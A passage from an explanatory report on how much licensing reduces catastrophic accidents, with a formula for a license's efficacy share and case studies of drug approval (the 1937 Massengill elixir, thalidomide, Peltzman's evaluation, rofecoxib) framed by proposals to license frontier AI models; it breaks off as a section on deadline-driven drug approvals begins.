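# How much licensing reduces catastrophic accidents, and what a license for frontier AI models could achieve

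## What a license does and how its effect on accidents can be measured

A license is permission from a public authority without which an activity or product is illegal. Governments license doctors, power reactors, aircraft designs and new drugs, though the permission often has another name. New drugs receive approval, for example, and aircraft designs receive type certification from the aviation authority. Under the US *Administrative Procedure Act*, the word "license" covers permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, charters and other forms of permission from a federal agency.

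Since 2023 legislators, researchers and the heads of several AI companies have called for a license for frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Many of them had in mind the review that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out before a drug can be sold. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, complained that the comparison had so far relied on "vague metaphors", and they doubted that frontier AI meets the conditions such a review needs. It is easier to study how much licensing has reduced the risk of serious accidents where governments already use it, and which parts of a license caused the reduction.

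### Approval regulation and its neighbors

Some licenses require little more than a form and a fee, but approval regulation requires test results. Carpenter and Ezell define it as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product before some further step, such as putting it on sale, and then uses the data to decide whether the firm may take that step. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing frontier AI on the model of aircraft certification, uses a stricter definition, under which the experiments must demonstrate that the product is safe. The two definitions can lead to different decisions when the tests are inconclusive. Under the stricter one, the firm has not shown that its product is safe, while under the looser one the regulator may still weigh what is known against the product's benefits. Drug regulators do weigh the two. In *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005),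 its advice to drug companies on safety testing, the FDA accepts more uncertainty about a drug's risks when the drug offers patients an important benefit that nothing else does.

The American drug license grew out of a mass poisoning in 1937, when firms did not have to test their drugs before selling them. *Certified Safe* recounts that a chemist at the S.E. Massengill company developed a liquid form of a common strep drug, which the company's laboratory cleared after checking its flavor, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a deadly poison, and more than 100 people died before FDA inspectors had retrieved the remaining stock. The following year, Congress passed a law requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

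Under liability, the state lets a firm sell its product, but a court makes it pay if somebody is harmed, which gives the firm a reason to be careful beforehand. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four considerations that decide whether liability or regulation controls a given risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the whole harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. The injurer's ability to pay matters a great deal for catastrophes. A firm with assets of $1 billion that might cause $50 billion of damage can lose at most $1 billion, so liability gives it no financial reason to care about the other $49 billion. Knowledge of the risk often favors liability, since a firm usually understands its own product better than an official does.

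Disclosure rules require a firm to report something to the authorities or the public, but the firm does not need anyone's consent to proceed. For example, a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required developers of certain large AI models to report test results to the government, but they could release the models whatever the results were. Voluntary standards, such as those of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe good practice, and firms can ignore them unless a law or contract makes them binding. The European Union's AI Act is closer to a license because it requires high-risk systems to be assessed against standards before deployment. But Carpenter and Ezell distinguish it from approval regulation, which combines compulsory experiments with a regulator's veto.

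These instruments nearly always operate together. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) found that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because the regulator knows too little about the risk, and liability deters less when injurers escape suit or cannot pay. A license's own effect is therefore hard to measure, since the license is almost never the only thing keeping firms careful.

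### The efficacy share

The quantity of interest is the efficacy share, E, the fraction of the original risk that a license removes:

E = 1 − (risk with the license / risk without it)

If a product would cause ten deaths a year without a license and causes seven with one, E is 0.3, meaning the license reduces risk by 30 percent. A license that increased risk would have a negative E. "Risk" here means expected harm, which can differ a lot from the harm in any particular year. The risk without a license is the risk in a world that lacks the license but still has courts, insurers and professional pride, and whatever else those would have led firms to do. E is hard to measure mostly because nobody observes that world, so its risk has to be guessed.

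A license can lower risk in several ways, and one formula holds them together:

E = c × [1 − (1 − i)(1 − g)(1 − m)] − a

Suppose a state that expects 100 serious injuries a year on fairground rides starts requiring a permit for each ride. The numbers in this example are invented.

- Coverage, c, is the fraction of the total risk that comes from actors and products the license reaches. If the law applies to commercial fairs and leaves out school fêtes and private gardens, and these account for a fifth of the injuries, c is 0.8.
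- Induced safety, i, is the fraction of covered risk that firms remove by what they change in order to qualify, before anyone rules on the application. Operators who expect an inspector to look at the brakes replace worn pads the week before. Let i be 0.3.
- The gate effect, g, is the fraction of the remaining risk that disappears because the regulator finds a hazard and has it fixed or blocked. It is itself a product, g = t × d × r. The share of the remaining risk that arises after the gate is t: a worker who falls while assembling the ride does so before any inspector has arrived, so t is 0.9. The chance that review detects the hazard is d, and the inspector finds a cracked weld half the time, which makes d 0.5. The chance that somebody then fixes or blocks the hazard is r. It is 0.8, because a few owners weld badly or talk their way past the inspector. Multiplied out, g is 0.36.
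- The monitoring effect, m, is the fraction of the risk still left that inspection, incident reports, repair orders and withdrawal remove after approval. Spot checks during the season, and an order to close a ride after a near miss, belong here. Let m be 0.25.
- Added risk, a, is new risk that the license itself causes, as a fraction of the original risk. Parents who see a certificate on the ticket booth may stop checking the safety bar themselves. Let a be 0.02.

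Of the 100 injuries, 20 happen on exempt rides, where the license has no effect. Of the other 80, operators' preparations prevent 24, leaving 56. The inspector's review prevents about 20 more, leaving 36, and monitoring prevents another 9, leaving 27. Adding back the 20 injuries on exempt rides and the 2 that the license causes gives 49, so E is about 0.51.

If the inspector in the example never found a hazard, g would be zero, but E would still be 0.36, because operators would have changed their pads and the spot checks would continue. The number of applications a regulator refuses is therefore a poor guide to what the license achieves. If the inspector found every hazard, E would rise only to 0.66. No improvement in inspection or monitoring could raise E above 0.8, because the law doesn't cover a fifth of the risk.

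The variables also depend on one another. Operators prepare for the inspection because they think a bad ride might fail it, and if they learned that nothing ever fails, i would presumably shrink. Carpenter and Ezell describe the mechanism for drugs. The regulator sets a higher standard for a launch than the firm would set for itself, so the firm runs more tests and runs them the way the regulator specifies. Most of the system's cost comes from those tests, and little from the final decision. A drug company also earns more from its newest products than from its old ones, which gives it reason to stay on good terms with an agency that will rule on the next one. This theory and institutional history give reason to believe that i is above zero, but they don't provide an estimate of its value.

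The success rate of spot checks also depends on the inspection that came before them. Hazards that survive an inspection are disproportionately hidden ones, such as fatigue deep inside an axle, and spot checks are likely to miss them too. An analyst who measured m as 0.25 on ordinary rides should use a lower figure for rides that have already passed. If m is 0.1, E in the example falls from 0.51 to 0.46. Multiplying success rates from separate studies will therefore tend to overstate a license's effect.

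### Why a falling accident rate proves little

*Certified Safe* calls the American certification of aircraft "remarkably successful", citing 2024 figures that show only two deaths in commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. These figures show that the industry is extremely safe, but not how much of that safety came from licensing. The death total is also so small that one crash killing a hundred people would multiply it by about fifty.

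A fall in injuries after a licensing law does not by itself show how much the license achieved, because other causes also reduce injuries over the same decades. Technology improves, courts and insurers make carelessness more expensive, professions tighten their norms, and engineers learn from earlier failures. Suppose injuries on rides fall by 60 percent in the twenty years after the permit law. If the other causes alone would have reduced injuries by 20 percent, injuries would have been at 80 percent of their old level without the law. They are at 40 percent, so the license halved them and E is 0.5. If the other causes alone would have reduced injuries by 50 percent, the same 60 percent fall gives an E of only 0.2. If they would have reduced injuries by 60 percent, the license had no effect, and if by 70 percent, it increased injuries.

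The causes act at the same time and also influence one another. Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA's standards of review developed together with pharmacology and experimental method, and that cancer researchers, especially at the US National Cancer Institute, shaped the agency's view of testing in phases. Better science made the review stricter. It very probably made the drugs better too, so a researcher who compares strict decades with lax ones will also credit the license with improvements that came from the science.

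Comparing accidents before and after a licensing law tends to overstate the law's effect. Legislatures often act after a disaster, as Congress did in 1938, and an exceptionally bad year is usually followed by a more ordinary one whatever the legislature does. The comparison may instead understate the effect if the license comes with a duty to report accidents, because more accidents are then recorded even if the danger falls.

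Catastrophes are also so rare that a license's effect on them is hard to measure. Suppose a country would suffer one every twenty years on average, and a license halves that rate. If the events are independent, the chance of having none in twenty years is about 37 percent without the license and 61 percent with it. Twenty years with no catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the license works, because that could easily happen even if the license had no effect.

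### Four kinds of comparison

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told governments that it takes careful research to pinpoint what a particular regulatory procedure has caused, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Processes Around the World* (2014). The Regulatory Review has also published a ranking of research designs, with randomized experiments first, statistical studies of observational data second, and matched case studies third. Random assignment is hard to imagine for the licenses that matter most here, since no government is likely to exempt a randomly chosen half of its reactors from review. In practice, the evidence consists of four kinds of observational comparison, which differ considerably in reliability.

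Comparing accidents before and after a law is the weakest method, for the reasons just given. It is stronger if the researcher also tracks places that did not change their law. When Connecticut cracked down on speeding in the 1950s, Campbell and Ross, in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, used the episode to examine how to judge change in a group that nobody had chosen at random. A companion article, *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment*, applied a design that follows several groups over time. If deaths fall just as fast in neighboring states without a crackdown, researchers cannot credit the crackdown with the improvement.

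Comparing countries over the same period ensures that worldwide progress in technology affects both sides of the comparison. But countries with demanding regulators also tend to be wealthier and have good hospitals and functioning courts, which makes licensing look more effective than it is. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a company that redesigns a device to satisfy the strictest regulator will often sell the same device everywhere, making countries with lax rules safer too. There is no reason to expect these two biases to cancel out.

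Licensed and exempt products can be compared within a single country and year, but lawmakers exempt products for a reason. Under a 1976 law, the FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by how much danger a failure would pose to the patient, and applies more controls to the more dangerous ones. Licensed devices could therefore injure more people than exempt ones even if the license worked well. The comparison becomes informative when similar products fall on different sides of the boundary, or when a regulator moves a product from one class to another.

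Comparing strict and lenient review by the same agency could give the most trustworthy evidence, because the industry, the courts and the state of the science are the same for both. But agencies rarely choose at random which products get lenient review. FDA staff wrote in 2005 that drugs for life-threatening diseases are often approved on relatively small safety databases, which leaves more uncertainty about their side effects. If such drugs later need more warnings, the reason may be the thinner evidence, or it may be that the drugs are harsher and the patients sicker. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher needs cases in which the leniency of the review is unrelated to the danger of the product.

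Even a perfect study of this last kind would measure only part of E. Firms on both the strict and the lenient track had to prepare for a review, so the comparison misses most of the induced safety and captures only the effect of somewhat more scrutiny on somewhat similar products. Before-and-after and cross-country studies cover all of E but have the worst confounding. An estimate for a complete licensing regime therefore has to combine their weak evidence about the total effect with better evidence about parts of it.

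### The rule of three

The detection chance d in the formula has a limit that follows from arithmetic alone. A test program may produce no failures because the product is safe, or because the program was too small to reveal a rare failure. The rule of three gives the smallest failure rate that a test program with no failures can rule out.

Let p be the true chance of failure in each trial, and let the trials be independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record is, by convention, the one at which such a record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

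(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. So n × p is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. With 100 trials the rule gives 3 percent, and the exact answer is 2.95 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for n above 30 and addressed it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no complications. Fifty such operations without a death are compatible with a death rate of nearly 6 percent. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, applies the rule to proofreading. A proofreader who finds no typo in 20 pages can put the share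 of pages with a typo below 15 percent, and after 200 clean pages below 1.5 percent.

If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a given harm, we can rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence. Reaching 99 percent confidence takes about 4,600 patients, which is within the range of 3,000 to 5,000 in *Statistician expert witnesses in agreement on relative hazards*. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes ten times as many patients at either confidence level.

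Actual programs are often smaller. The FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) is an international guideline for drugs taken long-term for conditions that are not life-threatening. It puts the total number of people treated at about 1,500, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious event, the guideline counts this as reasonable assurance that the one-year rate is no higher than 3 percent, an application of the rule of three. Regulators openly accept that they cannot expect trials before approval to characterize harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

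A bound of this sort is easy to misread as an estimate. A drug with no liver injuries in 3,000 patients may well have a true rate of zero. Companies sometimes use the bound to assign a frequency to side effects that doctors first report after approval, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a harm look more common than it is. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* objects that combining several bounds exaggerates the risk further. If ten different harms are all absent from 3,000 patients, the ten separate bounds add up to 1 in 100, although the same patients show that the rate of all ten together is probably below 1 in 1,000. Prior knowledge also matters. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback grant that the rule is very accurate for large n and discuss the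 role that prior knowledge should play. After 3,000 patients without a liver injury, a close chemical relative of a known liver poison deserves more suspicion than a drug with no such relatives.

The rule can also understate the risk. It assumes that the trials resemble later use and that an event would be recognizable if it occurred. A harm that takes two years to develop will not appear in a one-year study, however large. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, which describes a planned safety study of an inhaled painkiller, calculated that 1,250 patients without a liver event would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 liver events were expected in that population even without the drug, so the study needed a comparison group to separate the drug's effect from the background rate.

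The same arithmetic applies to evaluating the license itself. An evaluator who relies only on a country's accident record needs sixty years without a catastrophe to conclude with 95 percent confidence that the country's catastrophe rate is below one every twenty years.

The rule sets an upper limit on d for the reviewer of a single product. A harm that strikes 1 patient in 100 will almost certainly appear among 3,000 people. A harm that strikes 1 in 10,000 has about a 26 percent chance of appearing at least once among 3,000 people, and a 14 percent chance among 1,500. If a million people then take the drug, about 100 of them will suffer the rarer harm.

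## Drug approval: what testing before sale catches and misses

Drugs offer the best evidence on the detection chance d. Companies test them on people before sale and doctors report harms afterwards, so researchers can count both the dangerous drugs that testing stopped and those that reached patients.

### From animal tests to approval

A company first gives the compound to several species of animals, often at doses far above what a patient would take, and looks for organ damage, tumors and harm to offspring. These tests reveal strong poisons cheaply, but people react to many drugs in ways that animals don't. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that animal tests identify only 19 percent of serious human side effects. Several of its authors belong to organizations that oppose animal testing or develop alternatives to it. The estimate also covers only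 harms that emerged after approval, so it leaves out the poisons that animal tests had already stopped.

If the animal results look acceptable, the company asks the FDA for permission to test the drug on people. Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 100 healthy volunteers, who take rising doses under close observation. Researchers learn how the body handles the drug and find common harms that appear quickly. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients with the disease take the drug, and researchers look for signs that it works and for side effects that healthy volunteers didn't have.

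Phase 3 typically involves 300 to 3,000 patients, some of whom take a placebo or an older drug instead of the new one. This comparison group helps researchers separate the new drug's side effects from illnesses the patients would have had anyway.

FDA staff then examine the results. They can approve the drug, refuse it, ask for another trial, or restrict its use and require warnings. Their review can catch a danger that the company overlooked or played down, but only if it showed up in the trials. The Hospitalist reports that most pivotal trials, the ones that approval is based on, enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

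### How many drugs testing stops

*Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (Hwang, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) covers 640 new drugs that entered pivotal trials between 1998 and 2008. The FDA approved 230 of them. Companies abandoned 344 without approval anywhere, 195 mainly for lack of benefit and 59 mainly for safety. Late-stage testing therefore stopped about 9 percent of the drugs on safety grounds, or roughly one for every four that the FDA approved.

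Of the 59 drugs, ten raised the risk of death and another 18 had serious effects such as cancer, stroke or sepsis. In 21 cases, the company either disclosed no details or faced a demand for more safety testing. Late-stage testing therefore stopped 28 drugs with clear evidence of death or serious harm in patients, about 4 percent of the drugs that reached it.

Filipova and colleagues put the failure rate for drugs entering human trials (phase 1) at about 91 percent in the 2010s, or about 9 approvals for every 100 drugs. Estimates of the share of failures due to safety vary. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes*, a review of laboratory tests for heart damage, gives 28 percent for late failures in 2011–2012 and 24 percent for failures from phase 2 onward in 2013–2015, among those with a stated reason. Hwang and colleagues give 17 percent. Applying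 this range to all 91 failures suggests that testing stops about 15 to 25 of every 100 drugs for safety. This estimate is crude because none of the three percentages covers phase 1, where toxicity is a common reason to stop.

Companies also drop many compounds before any person takes them. Understanding Animal Research's *Why do so many promising compounds never become drugs?* describes a 2015 analysis for which AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer pooled their records of failed compounds, including those that failed in the laboratory.

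None of these numbers measures the share of risk that the license removes. Even without an FDA, companies that feared lawsuits would have abandoned some of these drugs. But a drug that fails for lack of benefit may also have been dangerous, and nobody finds out. Most of the safety failures happened before the FDA ruled on an application, so they count mainly toward induced safety, i, rather than the gate effect, g.

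### What a small test would have caught in 1937

Massengill's liquid sulfanilamide killed 105 of the 353 people known to have taken it, about 30 percent. At that rate, a trial on ten patients would have had a 97 percent chance of producing at least one death, and a test on a few rats would have revealed the danger without any human deaths. The company ran neither test. The FDA could seize the stock only because Massengill had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not; under another name, it would have been legal to sell.

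Almost any compulsory test would have caught a harm this strong and this quick, even without a clever reviewer. It is less clear whether licensing explains the absence of similar American disasters since 1938, because the scandal alone would have taught drug companies to test their solvents. Diethylene glycol has since killed people in countries with weaker drug control, including Panama in 2006 and probably the Gambia in 2022. But those deaths came from contaminated medicines rather than untested recipes, so they are better evidence about factory inspection than about approval.

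### Thalidomide and one reviewer's doubts

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and pregnant women in many countries took it for morning sickness. The drug can stop a baby's limbs from forming if taken early in pregnancy. Estimates of affected births center on about 10,000 worldwide, perhaps 4,000 to 5,000 of them in West Germany. The FDA counted 17 in the United States.

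The William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States in September 1960. Under the 1938 law, an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the review period. By November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia had connected the drug with birth defects, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

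Canada's experience suggests roughly what would have happened if the United States had approved thalidomide. Canadian officials let Merrell sell the drug for about a year from April 1961, and more than 100 affected children were born. The United States had about nine times as many births, so the same rate would have produced roughly 1,000 cases. West Germany's average rate was closer to one case per 1,000 births, which would have meant about 4,000 American cases in a single year. The 17 actual American cases were about 98 percent fewer than even the lower estimate.

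The judgment of Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, helped keep thalidomide off the US market. A more trusting reviewer could have let the application through under the same law. Kelsey had no evidence of birth defects when she began to object. She objected at first because there was little data on how the body absorbed the drug. Later, reports of nerve damage made her ask whether it was safe in pregnancy. The tests that companies normally ran in 1960 would probably not have revealed the risk of birth defects.

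Regulators elsewhere who faced the same decision were divided. Canada and Sweden also required official consent before a drug could go on sale, and both accepted thalidomide, while East Germany's expert committee refused it. The law allowed officials to wait if they were skeptical, but not all of them were. There are too few cases to calculate a success rate, but crediting the American regime with the full 98 percent is too generous, and about half seems more defensible.

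Waiting worked because people in other countries were already taking thalidomide. Its use by pregnant women in Europe provided the safety evidence that Merrell's application lacked. If every country had held the drug back until the same day, waiting would have given American regulators no such evidence.

The drug also reached American patients without approval. Merrell had given it to more than 1,000 doctors for what it called experimental use, which the law barely regulated. Public alarm about this helped pass the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which gave the FDA authority over clinical trials, removed the deadline for its decisions, and required proof that a drug is effective as well as safe.

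### What the 1962 amendments cost

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) is the best-known attempt to evaluate that law. Sam Peltzman, an economist, asked whether patients gained more from avoiding useless drugs than they lost from having fewer new drugs. He left drug safety to a separate, larger study, and he acknowledged that the FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market under the old law.

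New drugs had certainly become scarcer. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities a year in 1951–1962, meaning drugs with a single active ingredient never sold before. In 1963–1970 the average was 16.1. To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman fitted a simple model to the years 1948–1962:

n = a + bX + cP − kN

Here n is the number of new entities in a year, X reflects earlier prescription sales, P reflects earlier spending on doctors, and N is the number of entities already introduced. In the model, companies want a larger stock of drugs when the market is bigger, and each year they close a fraction k of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have. The fitted k was 0.67. Projected beyond 1962, the model predicted 41 new drugs a year, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the amendments.

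He then valued the missing drugs using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. From prescription data he estimated that one year's new drugs yielded an annual surplus of $51.9 million before the amendments and $9.9 million after them. If the loss of $42 million a year is permanent, its present value at a 10 percent discount rate is $420 million.

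Some of that apparent value might not have been real if doctors had been prescribing drugs that didn't work. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would discover this by using the drugs, and that sales of the useless ones would then fall. But drugs introduced in 1960–1962 had an average market share of 8.3 percent both one year and four years after launch. He estimated that buyers wasted only $0.4 million on ineffective drugs in the first year. Allowing for such waste, he calculated that the amendments cost consumers $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

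He also compared these results with expert opinion, using a 1971 guide from the American Medical Association. Counting every doubt against a drug, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–1962 and 9 of 94 from 1964–1970 as ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative. The drop suggests an improvement, but even eliminating all the waste he calculated from these ratings would not have made up for the lost surplus.

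The study's reception was hostile. Senator Gaylord Nelson reacted to the results after Milton Friedman publicized them in *Newsweek* in 1973, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976). A 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website reports that policy experts gave this line of research an "exceedingly chilly reception." *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) was a comment on the study in the same journal. Reason had predicted that the FDA's defenders would reject the premise that consumers can judge whether a drug works.

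That premise is the weak point. Many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor who prescribes a useless drug will still see people get better and may go on prescribing it for years. Steady sales are therefore poor evidence that a drug works. The amendments also ordered a review of older drugs, and by 1984 the FDA had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that useless drugs were a trivial problem. The discrepancy may arise partly because Peltzman's main estimate leaves out combinations of existing ingredients, which far outnumbered new entities and which the medical association's guide often criticized.

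His evidence that the law reduced innovation is better, but it has weaknesses. His model rests on 15 annual observations, and introductions had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. A comparison with Britain, which had no equivalent law, supports his conclusion. Americans introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as the British in 1960–1961 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–1971. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, likewise found that regulation was a major cause of higher costs and risks in developing drugs. The amendments probably kept a substantial number of useful drugs from patients or delayed them.

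This affects a license's efficacy share mostly as added risk, a, because a death caused by a good drug's late arrival counts as much as one caused by a bad drug. Peltzman's $400 million can't be converted into a value for a, because it measures what buyers would have paid, not how many would have lived. His paper also doesn't show how many injuries the stricter testing prevented.

### How often approved drugs turn out to be dangerous

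Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. HealthDay (2017) reported that over a median of 11.7 years after approval, they found 123 safety events affecting 32 percent of the drugs. These were 61 new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label), 59 safety communications (in which the FDA alerts the public to a risk), and 3 withdrawals for safety.

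About 71 of the approved drugs, or 32 percent, turned out to have a serious risk that nobody had fully recognized before they went on sale. In a roughly overlapping period, Hwang and colleagues found 59 drugs that companies abandoned for safety reasons in late trials. So for every drug that late testing stopped as dangerous, about one other reached the market with such a risk. The comparison is loose, and the risks that got through were presumably milder on average, since the FDA let nearly all of these drugs stay on sale with a warning. Only 1.4 percent of the approved drugs left the market for safety reasons.

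The number of safety events also doesn't show how many people were harmed, because a safety event may follow many deaths or a few suspicious reports. A regulator that watches more carefully will issue more warnings. A drug without a safety event may be safe, or nobody may have looked closely enough to find the harm.

These discoveries can take years. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older estimate that a new drug has a 20 percent chance of getting a boxed warning or leaving the market within 25 years. In that research, half of the new boxed warnings came more than seven years after the drug's introduction.

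*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011–2020 that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence of benefit. Thirty-six of them, or 69 percent, later had some safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were ordinary additions to the warnings section of the label, which Downing and colleagues did not count in their earlier study. The events they did count, boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals, numbered 12 in total, so at most 23 percent of the drugs had one. Cancer drugs are also unusually toxic, and doctors had less time to discover problems with the recent ones, so the comparison is not good evidence that testing before approval has become either better or worse.

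### Rofecoxib

The painkiller rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, shows how a large testing program can miss a harm that goes on to injure a great many people. Merck developed it to relieve arthritis with less stomach damage than older painkillers cause. The FDA approved it in May 1999, after studies in about 5,000 people, most of whom took it for months rather than years.

Rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, which are already common among older people with arthritis. A doctor whose patient had a heart attack had no particular reason to suspect the painkiller. The first strong signal came from a trial of more than 8,000 patients that Merck ran to prove the drug was gentler on the stomach. In the final count, 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. Since nobody in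 the trial took a placebo, its results could not show which drug accounted for the difference, and the FDA did not add the finding to the label until 2002.

The answer came from a trial that Merck had started for yet another reason, to see whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon. About 2,600 people took either the drug or a placebo, and Merck planned to follow them for three years. Forty-six people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event (1.50 per 100 patient-years), compared with 26 on placebo (0.78). Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after some 80 million people worldwide had taken it.

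These rates show why the trials before approval had so little chance of revealing the danger. Suppose 1,000 people take the drug for six months and another 1,000 take a placebo. We would expect about 7.5 events in the first group and 3.9 in the second, a difference that chance easily produces. A standard approximation gives the total number of events that a trial with two equal groups needs in order to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubled risk:

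4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln 2)² ≈ 65

At an average of 1.14 events per 100 patient-years, that takes about 5,700 patient-years. A company would have to enroll more than 11,000 people in a six-month trial, or about 1,900 in a three-year one. The colon trial was barely large and long enough.

The delay in withdrawing rofecoxib after its approval is harder to excuse. Peter Jüni and colleagues pooled the available trials in 2004 and concluded that there had been enough evidence of harm by the end of 2000. By then, trial patients on rofecoxib had had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as those in the comparison groups. Merck disputed the choice of trials. If Jüni and colleagues were right, the drug stayed on sale for almost four years after the evidence was sufficient.

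Nobody knows how many people rofecoxib harmed. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, first used the records of a large health insurer to estimate that it had caused about 28,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States from 1999 to 2003. He later used the higher risks found in Merck's own trials and estimated 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease, of which he thought 30 to 40 percent were fatal. Merck rejected this calculation, which assumes that ordinary users faced the same relative risk as the patients in the trials. The two estimates count somewhat different things, but even the lower one makes rofecoxib hundreds of times more harmful than the elixir of 1937, although the United States by then had one of the strictest drug licenses in the world.

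### Studies that companies promised to finish

When questions remain at approval, the FDA can let a drug go on sale and require the company to keep studying it. These studies could find what earlier trials were too small or too short to show, but companies often finish them late. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, found that five years after the drugs approved in 2008 had gained approval, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 studies the FDA had required for them (31 percent).

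Steve Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues found a somewhat better record for 614 studies that the FDA required in 2009 and 2010. According to MedShadow, companies had finished 54 percent of them after five to six years and had not started about 20 percent. The FDA replied, in a statement quoted in The Rheumatologist, that new scientific findings and changes in medical care can make a study impractical or unnecessary. This is surely true of some studies, since recruiting patients for a placebo group is difficult once any doctor can prescribe the drug. In those cases, though, the FDA has approved a drug on the promise of evidence that it will never receive.

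More recent figures are much higher. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, describes an analysis of 370 drugs approved from 2016 to 2023, of which 59 had such obligations, totaling 88 trials. Companies had completed 76 of those trials (86 percent) by the end of 2023, compared with 54 percent in the earlier work. The two counts evidently cover different kinds of obligation, since the older one included 614 studies in two years and the newer one 88 trials in eight, so the higher rate may not mean that companies have become much more diligent. The newer analysis also found that companies published the results of 75 percent of completed safety trials, compared with 94 percent of trials on whether the drug works.

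### Common, rare and delayed harms

The table gives the chance that a testing program reveals each harm if 1,000 patients take the drug for six months and another 1,000 take a placebo. For harms that patients don't otherwise suffer, this means the chance that at least one case occurs. For the increase in clotting, it means the chance of a statistically significant difference between the two groups.

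| Harm | Chance that the trials reveal it |
|---|---|
| Kills 3 in 10 patients within days, like the 1937 elixir | Practically 100% |
| Strikes 1 patient in 100 within six months | More than 99.9% |
| Strikes 1 in 1,000 within six months | 63% |
| Strikes 1 in 10,000 within six months | 10% |
| Doubles the rate of heart attacks and strokes, like rofecoxib | About 20% |
| Appears only after two years of use | 0% |

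These are upper limits, because somebody also has to recognize that the drug caused the case. A single liver failure among 1,000 patients may look like a coincidence. The table doesn't apply to thalidomide's birth defects, which occurred only when women took the drug early in pregnancy. A trial of any size would have missed them if it included no such women.

For common and immediate harms, d is close to 1, and compulsory testing probably removes most of the risk that companies would otherwise leave. For rare harms, d may be 0.1 or 0.2, and a larger trial raises it roughly in proportion to the trial's size. For delayed harms, d can be zero.

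The harms that testing before sale misses can be large. Rofecoxib's excess risk was about one event for every 140 patient-years, which is not rare by the standards of drug safety. Testing missed it because the harm resembled an illness that patients already had, and it became a catastrophe because tens of millions of people took the drug before anyone was sure. Reducing harms of this kind depends mostly on the monitoring effect, m, and for rofecoxib that meant waiting five years for the results of a trial designed to study something else.

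## Stricter and looser approval compared: drug reviews and medical devices

The history of rofecoxib shows that a strict license can fail, but not how many additional dangerous products a looser one would let through. Few researchers have compared products that faced stricter and looser reviews, which is how that number could be estimated. *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, says that the evidence for the FDA's own policies is too weak to win a product FDA approval.

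### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees for reviewing their applications, and in return the agency has promised faster decisions. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the promise is to decide on 90 percent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

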